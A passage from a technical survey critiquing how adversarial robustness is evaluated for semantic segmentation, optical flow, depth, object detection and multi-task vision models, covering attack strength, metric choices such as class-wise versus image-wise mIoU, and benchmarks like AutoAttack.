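Some recent defence papers still use the kind of evaluation that made DDC-AT look robust. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training attack called EroSeg. It begins with pixels that the model classifies correctly but with confidence below 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.91 after one iteration and 0.98 after three, so that the attack spreads from uncertain pixels to more stable ones. Foreground pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Training combines the loss on these perturbed images with the loss on clean ones.

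Song and colleagues compared it with training on four other attacks, including RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries. They tested all the resulting models with C&W and with 10 and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table lists the mIoU of DeepLabv3 models on Pascal VOC after training with seven attack steps.

| Training attack | Clean | C&W | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
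|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.8% | 52.6% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 52.3% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 51.6% | 37.2% | 25.1% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 52.8% | 39.1% | 26.0% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

Every model loses 12 or 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, so the scores had not settled when the evaluation stopped. At 20 steps, EroSeg leads RP-PGD by 0.6 points. A longer attack could easily reverse that lead, since DDC-AT and PGD-AT had already changed places when the number of steps increased.

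The PGD attacks may not have used the whole budget of 8/255. The paper lists an α of 0.001 without defining it, but α is the usual symbol for step size. If the PGD tests used that step size and started from the clean image, 20 steps could change a colour value by at most 0.02, about two thirds of the budget, and 10 steps by at most about a third. That would help to explain why the scores fall so steeply.

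The same paper includes a stronger attack, EroSeg. In their comparison of attacks, Song and colleagues report that EroSeg reduces mIoU below 3% within ten iterations, apparently on undefended models, whereas ten steps of PGD left their standard DeepLabv3 with 8.6%. They did not report results for EroSeg, SegPGD or CosPGD against the defended models. They also did not use SEA, although Croce and colleagues had released its code.

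The evaluation is therefore much weaker than the one that DDC-AT failed. EroSeg training gave the best clean score of the five methods in the table and may well be a better way to train. But its mIoU of 26.6% after 20 steps of PGD is weak evidence of robustness, because DDC-AT still had 19.0% after 20 steps and almost nothing under SEA at a quarter of the budget.

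## Metrics and image handling that hide failures

Under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues at 8/255, the smaller PIR-AT UPerNet has an mIoU of 32.8% if the evaluator pools pixels over the whole test set, but 13.2% if they average over images. Both figures come from the same perturbed images, so the gap is due to the metric alone.

### Pooling pixels or averaging images

With C classes and N images, and with TP_cn, FP_cn and FN_cn as the pixel counts for class c in image n, the two metrics are

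class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σₙ TP_cn / Σₙ (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ],

image-wise mIoU = (1/N) Σₙ (1/C) Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ].

Class-wise mIoU adds up pixels across all test images before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose two test images each contain one bird, covering 9,000 pixels in the first and 100 in the second, and the model segments both perfectly. An attack then makes the model label the small bird as background but leaves its other predictions unchanged. The class-wise IoU for birds falls from 1 to 9,000/9,100, or 0.99, while the image-wise average falls from 1 to (1 + 0)/2, or 0.50.

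This bias also affects scores on clean images. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) compared a UNet, which struggles with large objects close to the camera, with a DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. When pixels were pooled across images, the IoU for trucks was 65.6% for the UNet and 81.5% for the DeepLabV3. When the IoU was averaged over images instead, the scores were 53.0% and 53.9%. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recounts that the creators of Cityscapes had also noticed the bias and proposed an IoU that adjusts for the size of each object.

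### Size bias in robust models

The choice of metric can change which robust model looks best. The table shows Pascal VOC results from Halmosi and colleagues, with the clean score first and the score under all ten attacks second. The PSPNet is the one they trained entirely on images perturbed by SegPGD.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT UPerNet, smaller | 92.8% / 71.8% | 72.1% / 32.8% | 74.1% / 13.2% |
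| PIR-AT UPerNet, larger | 93.1% / 70.6% | 73.5% / 32.7% | 75.1% / 12.9% |
| SegPGD-AT PSPNet | 79.1% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 5.9% | 36.1% / 13.3% |

Under attack, the UPerNets have more than five times the PSPNet's class-wise mIoU, but all three models have an image-wise mIoU of about 13%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the UPerNets learned to stay accurate on large objects by giving up accuracy on small ones. Their example images fit this explanation. The attacks remove small birds from the predictions completely, while part of a large bird remains, especially with the smaller UPerNet.

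However, lost small objects cannot explain the whole drop. The weakest of the ten attacks on the smaller UPerNet left 92.4% of pixels correct, less than half a point below the clean accuracy, and lowered class-wise mIoU by only 3 points, to 69.1%. Yet image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 20.0%, a loss of 54 of the 61 points that all ten attacks removed together.

Even a model that missed every object would often score higher than 20%. For example, if a bird covers a quarter of an image and the model labels everything as background, the IoU is 75% for background and 0% for the bird, and the mean is 37.5%. Something other than missing objects must have lowered the score.

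### Classes absent from an image

The most likely cause is the treatment of absent classes. According to Wang and colleagues, the average Pascal VOC validation image contains 11.59% of the dataset's 21 classes, or about 2.4 classes including background. When a class appears in neither the labels nor the prediction, its IoU is 0/0, so the evaluation code needs a rule for it. The code can't have scored all absent classes as zero, because even a perfect model would then reach only about 12%, and the clean score is 74.1%.

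Another common rule is to skip a class only if it appears in neither the labels nor the prediction. A single stray pixel can then lower the score a lot. Suppose an image contains background and a bird, each with an IoU of 0.9, so the image scores 0.9. If the model labels seven stray pixels as seven other classes, each of those classes enters the average with an IoU of zero, and the score falls to 1.8/9, or 0.2, even though nearly every pixel is still correct.

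Stray pixels like these would produce the UPerNet's image-wise mIoU of 20.0%, although a difference in how the code handled clean and attacked images could too. The PSPNet's score did not collapse in this way under the same weak attack. Its image-wise mIoU was 32.4%, even though it classified only 76.7% of pixels correctly.

The size bias is therefore plausible, but the fall to 13.2% does not measure it. A more direct test would group objects by size and count how many pixels in each group are still classified correctly after the attack. On datasets that label objects individually, this would need no new attacks.

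Wang and colleagues instead skip every class that is absent from the labels, even if the model predicts it. Stray pixels then barely affect the score, but large errors can also have little effect. If a model predicts a pedestrian on an empty road, the pedestrian class stays out of that image's average, and the only effect on the score is a slightly lower IoU for road.

Image-wise mIoU also favours classes that appear in many images. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a variant that averages each class's IoU over the images containing it, then averages over classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

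### The background

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set. A model that ignored the image and labelled every pixel as background would therefore have 74% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget, higher than the 71.8% of the smaller PIR-AT UPerNet. Class-wise mIoU would reveal that this model is useless, since it would score only 74%/21, or 3.5%. Image-wise mIoU would hide this if absent classes are skipped, because the model would then score roughly 30%, more than twice the UPerNet's score under attack.

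Halmosi and colleagues also computed every score without the pixels whose correct label is background. The table shows how this changes the results for two of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, all pixels | Accuracy, no background | Class-wise mIoU, all pixels | Class-wise mIoU, no background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD-AT PSPNet, clean | 79.1% | 38.5% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| SegPGD-AT PSPNet, attacked | 46.2% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
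| PIR-AT UPerNet, clean | 92.8% | 86.4% | 72.1% | 79.7% |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, attacked | 71.8% | 53.0% | 32.8% | 43.1% |

The PSPNet's robust accuracy of 46.2% comes almost entirely from background. On objects, its robust accuracy is 9.1%. Even on clean images, the PSPNet is only 5 percentage points more accurate than a model that always predicts background.

Leaving the background out of the evaluation can also make a model look more robust. It raises the attacked UPerNet's class-wise mIoU by 10 points. If an attack makes the model predict birds in an empty sky, those false positives lie on background pixels, so they are not counted when the background is left out.

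Croce and colleagues argue for keeping the background. They note that segmentation papers commonly exclude it, but an attacker would not attack only the other pixels, so a model needs to be robust everywhere. This is a good reason to count background errors, but not for letting one easy class dominate the accuracy. Reporting accuracy with and without the background avoids both problems.

The attack and the metric should also cover the same pixels. Of the ten attacks tested, the four minimum-perturbation attacks ignored background pixels, but the accuracy score on Pascal VOC included them. The mismatch mattered little on the standard version of the smaller UPerNet, where ALMAProx left 0.9% of all pixels correct. On the PIR-AT version, ALMAProx left 90.6% of all pixels and 81.7% of object pixels correct. It was weak even on the pixels it targeted, so ignoring the background was not the main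 reason it failed.

### Tiles, mirrored copies and crops

Research groups prepare the same test images differently, and papers do not always document how. Halmosi and colleagues had to learn some of the details from other groups' code. The table summarises the procedures they describe for Pascal VOC.

| Evaluation | Images under attack | Extra step for clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues; Gu and colleagues | Overlapping tiles, with predictions averaged where tiles overlap | Average with the prediction for a mirrored copy |
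| Croce and colleagues | Central 473 × 473 crop of a 512 × 512 image | None |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Whole image | None |

Averaging over tiles improves the result because each pixel in an overlap gets several predictions. The mirrored copy adds another prediction, but only on clean images. The PSPNet trained with DDC-AT has a published clean mIoU of 76.0%, while Halmosi and colleagues measured 67.5% on whole images without either step. For the standard PSPNet, the figures are 76.9% and 68.9%. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published values with the original procedures, so the gap of about 8 points comes from image handling.

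Using mirrored copies only for clean images overstates the damage an attack does. Even an attack that changed nothing would appear to lower the score, because the predictions on attacked images don't benefit from a mirrored copy. The clean score also looks too high when compared with results from other papers. Croce and colleagues list the DDC-AT model's clean mIoU as 76.0%, the same as the original paper, so part of its 7-point lead over their own PSPNet may come from image handling.

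Tiling also affects the attacked score, because the attack perturbs each tile separately. A pixel where two tiles overlap can have a different perturbation in each, so the averaged prediction does not belong to any single perturbed image. The attacked score is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true robust score, since that guarantee assumes one permitted perturbation per image. The score could be too low, because the attacker has more freedom than a real one would, or too high, because averaging can correct mistakes that the attack caused in only one tile.

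If a deployed system uses tiles or mirrored copies, they are part of the model. The evaluator should then compute one perturbation for the whole image, with gradients that pass through all the averaging, and score clean and attacked images the same way.

Clean and attacked images are cropped the same way, so cropping does not distort the comparison between them. But a 473 × 473 crop keeps only 85% of a 512 × 512 image, and the outer 15% is never attacked or scored. Objects near the edge may be cut off or disappear. For the larger PIR-AT UPerNet, clean mIoU was 76.6% on crops and 73.5% on whole images, while accuracy was 93.1% on both. For the smaller model, the difference between crop and whole-image mIoU was larger under attack than on clean images.

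Evaluating on whole images avoids the problems of cropping and tiling, but a paper still has to specify the image size. Halmosi and colleagues resize Pascal VOC images so that the longer side is 512 pixels according to the main text, but the shorter side according to the supplement. For a 500 × 375 photograph, the first rule produces a 512 × 384 image and the second a 683 × 512 image, which has almost 1.8 times as many pixels. Anyone reproducing the scores would need to check the code.

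### Which errors matter

Class-wise mIoU became the standard for good reasons. Wang and colleagues trace it to the Pascal VOC competition, which ranked models by average per-class accuracy in 2007. That metric ignores false positives, so it favoured models that overpredicted objects. The organisers switched to class-wise mIoU in 2008, and many later datasets adopted it. A robustness paper that dropped it would be hard to compare with almost all earlier work.

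On clean images, the choice of metric also seldom changes which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks and ranked them by their average position across ten datasets. Class-wise mIoU and their per-class average over images gave nearly the same order. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports strong correlations between pixel accuracy, average class accuracy and mIoU. Under attack, the metrics can disagree, as they did for the UPerNets and the PSPNet.

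Wang and colleagues also propose averaging scores over only the lowest-scoring images for each class, to show how a model does on its hardest cases. The share of images must be large enough that the score is above zero before an attack, or the score can't measure robustness. On Pascal Context, which labels the whole scene in Pascal VOC photographs, all 15 networks scored 0% on the worst 1% of clean images, so an attack could not lower that score any further.

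Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, observe that the field has no clear definition of robustness for segmentation. They define it as the worst score within the budget on any performance measure the evaluator chooses, such as accuracy on a chosen set of pixels, the IoU of one class, or a score based on how many pixels of a class the model misses. For a car, missing a distant pedestrian may matter far more than misplacing the edge of the road, so the evaluator could measure accuracy on pedestrian pixels alone. For a land-use map, the total area of each class matters most, so pooling pixels makes sense.

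The worst perturbation depends on the measure, so the attack should target the measure that the evaluator reports. An attack that maximises the number of wrong pixels gains little from misclassifying a 100-pixel bird. None of the ten attacks in the battery gives small objects extra weight, and one that did might lower the UPerNet's image-wise mIoU below 13.2%.

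## Depth estimation, optical flow, detection and multi-task models

Researchers have re-tested robustness claims far more for semantic segmentation than for any other dense prediction task. In object detection, a stronger attack has broken at least one published defence. Work on optical flow has mostly compared attacks on undefended networks, and robustness claims for depth estimation have hardly been re-tested.

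### Optical flow and the choice of target

An optical flow network predicts a vector for each pixel, giving its horizontal and vertical motion between two frames. The usual error measure is end-point error, the distance in pixels between two such vectors, averaged over the image. An untargeted attack pushes the prediction away from the correct flow, while a targeted attack pushes it towards a flow field the attacker chooses, often zero motion everywhere.

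Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, separate two quantities that earlier work had not clearly defined. Write f for the network's flow on clean frames, f′ for its flow on perturbed frames and t for the target. Within a fixed budget,

attack strength = mean ‖f′ − t‖, and adversarial robustness = mean ‖f′ − f‖.

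The first number is small when the attack is strong, and the second is small when the network is robust. Neither is computed from the true flow, both because it is unknown for a perturbed frame pair and to keep accuracy separate from robustness.

Their attack, PCFA, limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. It minimises

L(f′, t) + μ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − ε),

where a large μ makes it expensive to exceed the budget. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves. PCFA also writes each colour value as a function that can only take values between 0 and 1, so it never has to clip the image.

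The older global attack on optical flow, I-FGSM, divides the budget into N equal steps and stops after taking N steps. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, a colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps are in the same direction, which leaves no steps to refine the perturbation. PCFA came closer to the zero-flow target on all five networks tested. The comparison favours PCFA somewhat, because it measured perturbations by the norm that PCFA controls and ran PCFA for 20 steps but I-FGSM for ten.

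The choice of loss mattered much more than how the attack handled the colour range. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT, an accurate flow network, on the KITTI driving dataset with an average colour change of about 1.3/255. PCFA brought the flow to within an average of 3.54 pixels of zero when the loss was end-point error, and to within 7.46 pixels when it was squared error. With cosine similarity, which earlier flow attacks had used, the average stayed at 32.37 pixels, roughly the length of the unattacked flow. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, and a zero vector has no direction, so this loss could not guide the attack toward zero flow.

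The choice of target also affects how strong an attack appears. In classification, an attacker can run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the best result, but there is no finite list of flow fields to try. The same experiment included a second target, the original flow reversed, about 65 pixels from the original prediction. PCFA brought the prediction to within 18.84 pixels of this target. By the triangle inequality, the prediction must have moved by at least 46 pixels on average, whereas the zero-flow attack can have moved it by at most 36. Schmalfuss and colleagues nevertheless use the zero-flow attack for their robustness ranking, so their scores understate how far an attacker can push RAFT within that budget.

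### Which flow networks look robust

Schmalfuss and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, which must each work on many frame pairs, and compared them with an earlier attack that pastes a coloured disc into the frames. The table shows how far, in pixels, each attack moved the flow on KITTI.

| Attack | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWCNet | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured disc | 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
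| Universal PCFA | 3.29 | 2.25 | 2.99 | 3.52 | 3.81 |

RAFT is the most robust of the five networks under the disc attack but the second least robust under PCFA, while SpyNet moves from least robust to most robust. The two attacks have different threat models, so how well each one searches for damaging perturbations is not the only possible cause of the change in ranking. Still, an evaluator who used only the disc attack would have recommended the wrong network against faint, image-wide perturbations.

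*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2022) concluded that flow networks are robust to universal attacks, but that an attacker with access to the images and the model can steer them towards any output. PCFA weakens the first claim but does not overturn it. A universal perturbation changed RAFT's flow by 3.5 pixels, a serious error for many uses, but left most of the motion intact. In a white-box test, universal perturbations got no closer than 28.5 pixels to the zero-flow target, while perturbations made for a single frame pair got within 4 pixels.

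When PCFA attacks each frame pair separately, the accurate networks RAFT and GMA are the least robust, and SpyNet, the least accurate, is the most robust. Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion on a much larger scale in *FlowBench*, which covers 57 trained networks, nine attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption. They find that the networks with the best scores on standard benchmarks lack reliability. Another benchmark, *RobustSpring* (2025), covers flow and stereo but tests only image corruptions, not worst-case perturbations.

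No one has re-tested defences for optical flow in a comparable way. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tests its flow defence with ten steps of PGD on the end-point error. Ten steps were far too few to expose the weakness of DDC-AT in segmentation, so a ten-step test cannot establish that a flow defence works.

### CosPGD with continuous outputs

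For segmentation, CosPGD weights each pixel's loss by how closely the class probabilities match the correct answer. Flow has no class probabilities, so Agnihotri and colleagues apply the softmax to the pixel's raw outputs and to the target's, and take the cosine similarity of the results. An untargeted attack uses the similarity itself as the weight. A targeted attack uses

w = 1 − cos( softmax(f′), softmax(t) ),

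so pixels that have already reached the target stop influencing the attack.

If the target is (0, 0), its softmax is (½, ½). A predicted motion of (1, 0) then gets a weight of 0.09, (3, 0) gets 0.26 and (10, 0) gets 0.29. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels where the model still predicts motion, but it gives 3 pixels of motion almost the same weight as 10.

The softmax in CosPGD's weighting formula depends only on the differences between a pixel's outputs, so adding the same amount to every output doesn't change the weight. If the target motion is (0, 0), a predicted motion of (10, 10) has the same softmax and gets zero weight, even though it is 14 pixels from the target. In image restoration, where the outputs are colours, every shade of grey has the same softmax. Depth models have only one output per pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. Unless the code normalises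 over something other than the pixel's own outputs, untargeted CosPGD is then identical to PGD, and targeted CosPGD has no gradient.

The attack still works well on flow in practice. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT at 8/255 with a zero-flow target on KITTI and on the clean version of Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film. The figures show how far the predicted flow remains from the target, in pixels, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

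| Iterations | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, CosPGD | Sintel, PGD | Sintel, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

PGD and CosPGD are nearly equal for the first five iterations, after which CosPGD is stronger. On Sintel, PGD does not improve between 20 and 40 iterations, while CosPGD does. Both attacks used a fixed step size of 0.01. An adaptive step size might narrow the gap, as it did between losses in segmentation, but the experiment did not test one.

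CosPGD has no such advantage over PGD when the attack is untargeted. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the two attacks raised RAFT's mean error on KITTI by about the same amount, but that CosPGD produced fewer outliers, roughly defined as pixels where the flow estimate is off by more than 3 pixels. They interpret this as CosPGD spreading the damage more evenly. An evaluator who reports the outlier rate, as KITTI does, would find CosPGD the weaker attack.

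They also compared CosPGD with PCFA under a Euclidean limit and found the two about equal. On RAFT and KITTI, CosPGD ended 29.1 pixels from the zero-flow target and PCFA 29.2. The tie is suspect because PCFA had reached 3.54 on the same network in its original paper, and the new comparison was meant to use the same settings. It used images from a different part of KITTI, but that can hardly explain a gap of 25 pixels. Both attacks seem to have moved the flow very little, perhaps because of the budget or a fault in the code, so the tie does not show which is stronger when both work properly.

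Results on image deblurring are just as mixed. Attacks are compared by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the restored image, where a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. On NAFNet, a restoration network, five iterations lowered PSNR from 32.9 decibels to 8.7 with CosPGD and to 10.3 with PGD. After 20 iterations, the difference had shrunk to 0.1. On two other networks, the attacks never differed by more than 0.05. On an adversarially trained NAFNet, PGD was stronger after five and ten iterations, and CosPGD was stronger after 20.

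The number of iterations changed the ranking of the undefended networks under PGD. After five iterations, NAFNet looked slightly more robust than a simpler baseline network, but after 20, its PSNR was 5.9 and the baseline's was 7.9. CosPGD ranked the baseline higher from the start, so it saved computation here.

The defended restoration networks need to be tested with more attack iterations. They were trained on half clean images and half images from a one-step attack, much like the training method that failed in segmentation. The best of them, a version of Restormer, had a PSNR of 24.5 after 5 iterations of CosPGD, 23.5 after 10 and 21.6 after 20. It lost more between 10 and 20 iterations than between 5 and 10, so there is no sign that the score had settled.

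### Depth and disparity

An attacker targeting a depth network tries to increase the absolute or squared error of the predicted distances. Stereo networks instead estimate disparity, the horizontal offset of a point between the left and right camera images. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity.

The choice of loss matters because distance is inversely proportional to disparity. If distance in metres is 100 divided by disparity in pixels, a disparity of 2 pixels means a distance of 50 metres, and overestimating the disparity by one pixel changes it to 33 metres. At a disparity of 50 pixels, the same error changes the distance only from 2 metres to 1.96. An attack that maximises the average disparity error treats these errors as equal, so an evaluator who cares about depth should convert disparity to depth inside the loss.

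*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is the first robustness benchmark for disparity estimation. It supports four networks, none with an adversarial defence, and five attacks, including PGD, APGD and CosPGD. All the attacks are untargeted in the current version. If the code follows the published formula for CosPGD, that attack adds nothing to PGD here, because disparity is a single number per pixel.

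*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests three depth networks and two object detectors that combine camera images with radar. Its eight camera attacks are fixed distortions (ordinary blurs, motion blurs and the effect of an extra lens), not perturbations found by a search. In this paper, "attack strength" means the size of the distortion, such as the width of the blur.

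The camera distortions did severe damage, which is good evidence that these systems are fragile. The three radar attacks did much less, which the paper attributes partly to the way the systems filter and weight radar data. This is weaker evidence that the systems are robust to radar attacks, because an attacker who optimised false radar points against the model might do far more damage. Zhou and colleagues did not study white-box attacks or simultaneous attacks on both sensors.

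Defended depth networks do not seem to have undergone re-tests like those that overturned DDC-AT's robustness claims. High robustness scores for depth networks are therefore unconfirmed, and the segmentation re-tests give little reason to trust scores from a short PGD run.

### Why detection is harder to attack cleanly

Many object detectors score thousands of overlapping candidate boxes. Some give each candidate class scores, coordinates and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

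An attacker can lower a detector's objectness scores, change the class, move the box or invent new objects, and each aim suggests a different loss. Non-maximum suppression normally deletes duplicate boxes, but if an attack ruins the best box around a car, a slightly worse duplicate can survive and take its place. To hide the car, the attack has to ruin all the good candidates. Suppression also has no useful gradient, so attacks usually target the candidate boxes before this step.

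The main metric for object detection is average precision. Its common version, AP50, counts a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Detections are ranked by confidence over the whole test set, and the score accounts for both missed objects and false detections, averaged over classes. As with mIoU, an evaluator can't find the worst combination of attacks by treating each image separately, because a confident false detection in one image lowers the precision of detections in others.

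AP50 can also make an attack look too strong. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) discusses attacks that place a visible patch in the scene. If a detector covers a pedestrian with two boxes that each have an IoU of 0.45, AP50 counts one missed pedestrian and two false detections, even though a car using the detector would still detect the person. The paper also lists the losses of eight patch attacks, of which seven use objectness, alone or with the class score, and one uses only the class score.

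The one broad re-test of patch defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), runs 11 defences on 11 detectors against 13 attacks under common settings. It criticises earlier evaluations that measured only how well a defence located the patch, because the detector can still miss objects after the defence finds the patch.

### Detectors under a common attack

The most informative re-test with faint perturbations over the whole image comes from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). Earlier evaluations had used a one-step attack and PGD with a step as large as the entire budget. If such an attack starts from the clean image, each colour value can only be its original value or one of the two limits. Li and colleagues ran 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which was the strongest of the four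 step sizes they tried.

The attacks targeted the class loss alone, the box loss alone, and a combination that weights objects according to how common their class is in the image. The table shows AP50 for SSD, an early detector, on Pascal VOC at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| AARD | 75.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
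| MTD | 55.3% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 19.6% |
| CWAT | 54.2% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 20.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 20.3% |
| Plain, with a robust backbone | 58.2% | 25.2% | 44.8% | 24.7% |

AARD's published AP50 under the class attack was 41.5%. Using the released code and model, Li and colleagues kept the same budget and changed only the step size, which reduced AP50 to 0.7%. AARD uses a discriminator to distinguish clean images from attacked ones so that the network can handle them differently. The discriminator recognised only large perturbations and failed to detect an attack made in a series of small steps. AARD had also kept almost all of its clean accuracy, a warning sign that also made researchers suspicious of DDC-AT.

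MTD and CWAT keep some robustness under the stronger test, but neither clearly improves on plain adversarial training, which attacks the ordinary sum of the losses. MTD's training attack instead uses the larger of the class and box losses for each object, and CWAT's attack weights objects by class. The results still support adversarial training, but they no longer support these refinements.

An attack that succeeds on a standard model can still be too weak to test a defended one. On a standard Faster R-CNN, the class attack reduced AP50 to 0.1% and the box attack reduced it to 0.2%. On the adversarially trained version, the class attack reduced AP50 to 19.0%, but the box attack reduced it only to 40.3%. An evaluator who chose the box attack because it worked on the standard detector would have reported about twice the AP50 that the class attack left on the defended one.

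Combining the losses does not reliably strengthen the attack either. Li and colleagues adversarially trained several detectors on COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes, and attacked them at 4/255. On Faster R-CNN, the combined attack was weaker than the class attack alone, leaving an AP50 of 29.3% compared with 25.5%. On FCOS, it was slightly stronger, at 24.0% compared with 25.2%. Because the two losses share one perturbation, changes that move the boxes may displace changes that would have done more damage to the class predictions.

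As in segmentation, an adversarially trained backbone helps a great deal. With other settings fixed, it raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under the class attack from 15.7% to 29.0% on Pascal VOC. The rest of the detector mattered less. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR differ greatly in design, but with the same kind of robust backbone they all scored between 25% and 28% under the class attack on COCO. DN-DETR predicts a set of objects directly, without non-maximum suppression, so that step does not seem to be a major source of measured robustness.

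All these scores are still only upper bounds on robustness, because they come from 20 steps of PGD, and DDC-AT's score collapsed under longer and stronger attacks. A similar collapse is less likely for the adversarially trained detectors, which lost much more clean accuracy than DDC-AT did, but they were not tested in this comparison against attacks with hundreds of steps or an adaptive step size.

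### Multi-task models

A multi-task model shares one backbone between several outputs, such as segmentation, depth and surface direction. Mao and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes the model harder to attack. Suppose there are M tasks whose gradients with respect to the image have the same length g and point in unrelated directions. The gradient of the average loss then has length

‖(1/M) Σₘ ∇Lₘ‖ = g/√M.

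A small perturbation can raise the average loss over four tasks only half as fast as it could raise a single task's loss. Mao and colleagues also reported that training on several tasks made individual tasks more robust in their experiments.

The formula describes an attacker who has to damage every task at once. An attacker who targets only segmentation can follow the segmentation gradient, which still has length g unless training has changed it. The argument also assumes that the gradients are equally long. If the depth gradient is ten times as long as the segmentation gradient, an attack on the sum of the two losses will mostly follow the depth gradient, and segmentation will survive because the attack was barely directed at it.

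In 2022, Ghamizi and colleagues re-examined the claim that adding tasks makes a model more robust. They used an attack that balances the gradients of the tasks, and concluded that adding tasks or changing their weights can give a false sense of robustness. Their results support only the narrower claim that some combinations of tasks and weights make a model more robust. Evaluators therefore have to test each combination by attacking each task separately and all tasks together.

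Panoptic segmentation combines semantic segmentation with the separation of individual objects. Its usual score, panoptic quality, multiplies how well the model recognises segments by how accurately it outlines them. Li and colleagues compared their class attack with a published result by Daza and colleagues on the same type of undefended network. The older attack reduced panoptic quality to 12.3%, while theirs reduced it to 1.5%. The older paper also reported a score of 15.9% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues could not re-test that network because its code and weights were not public, so its score still comes from an attack that overstated the robustness of even an undefended model.

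### When an output can always get worse

In segmentation, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy wastes effort on pixels that are already misclassified. When the error is continuous, as in depth estimation and optical flow, no threshold marks a pixel as successfully attacked, so whether further effort on it is wasted depends on the metric.

Let d be the error at one flow pixel. If the loss is d, its gradient with respect to the predicted vector has length 1 however large the error is. If the loss is d², the length is 2d, so the pixels with the largest errors dominate. Suppose three pixels have errors of 0.5, 2 and 40. Each contributes a third of the total gradient length under d, but the pixel with error 40 contributes 94% under d². This split is even more uneven than the one cross-entropy produced in the earlier three-pixel example.

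If the evaluator reports the mean end-point error, attacking the third pixel still helps, because raising its error from 40 to 41 adds as much to the mean as raising another pixel's error from 2 to 3. Squared error is still a poor loss for the attack, since it would favour a small gain on the third pixel over larger gains elsewhere. If the evaluator instead reports the share of pixels with an error above 3, only the second pixel is worth attacking at first. This is the same problem as in segmentation, and a loss that ignores pixels well above the threshold would work better.

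In a targeted attack on optical flow, squared error gives little weight to pixels whose flow has reached the target, but also to pixels whose flow is still one or two pixels away from it. Many such small distances add up in the mean, which probably explains why attacks using squared error left RAFT's predictions twice as far from zero flow as attacks using the plain end-point error.

The original problem remains in detection's class loss, because an object that the detector already misses can still add to the sum. None of the three attacks that Li and colleagues compared excludes such objects from the loss. Masking them out might strengthen the attacks, but the mask would also have to account for duplicate boxes, since an object that seems lost can reappear when another candidate box replaces the first.

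## What a robustness benchmark should run and report

A benchmark tests many models with the same attacks and publishes the scores side by side. If the attacks are weak, a fragile model can rank near the top, and later papers may cite its rank as evidence of robustness. This problem arose in image classification before it did in dense prediction, and the main remedy there was to take the choice of attack away from the people proposing the defence.

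### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack has nothing for the user to tune, so researchers can't weaken the test of their own defence by choosing a bad step size or stopping early. It runs four attacks: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and a black-box attack called Square.

The attacks run in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Fragile models therefore take less compute to test. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack used 192 forward and backward passes per image on a model whose accuracy fell to zero and 6,687 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

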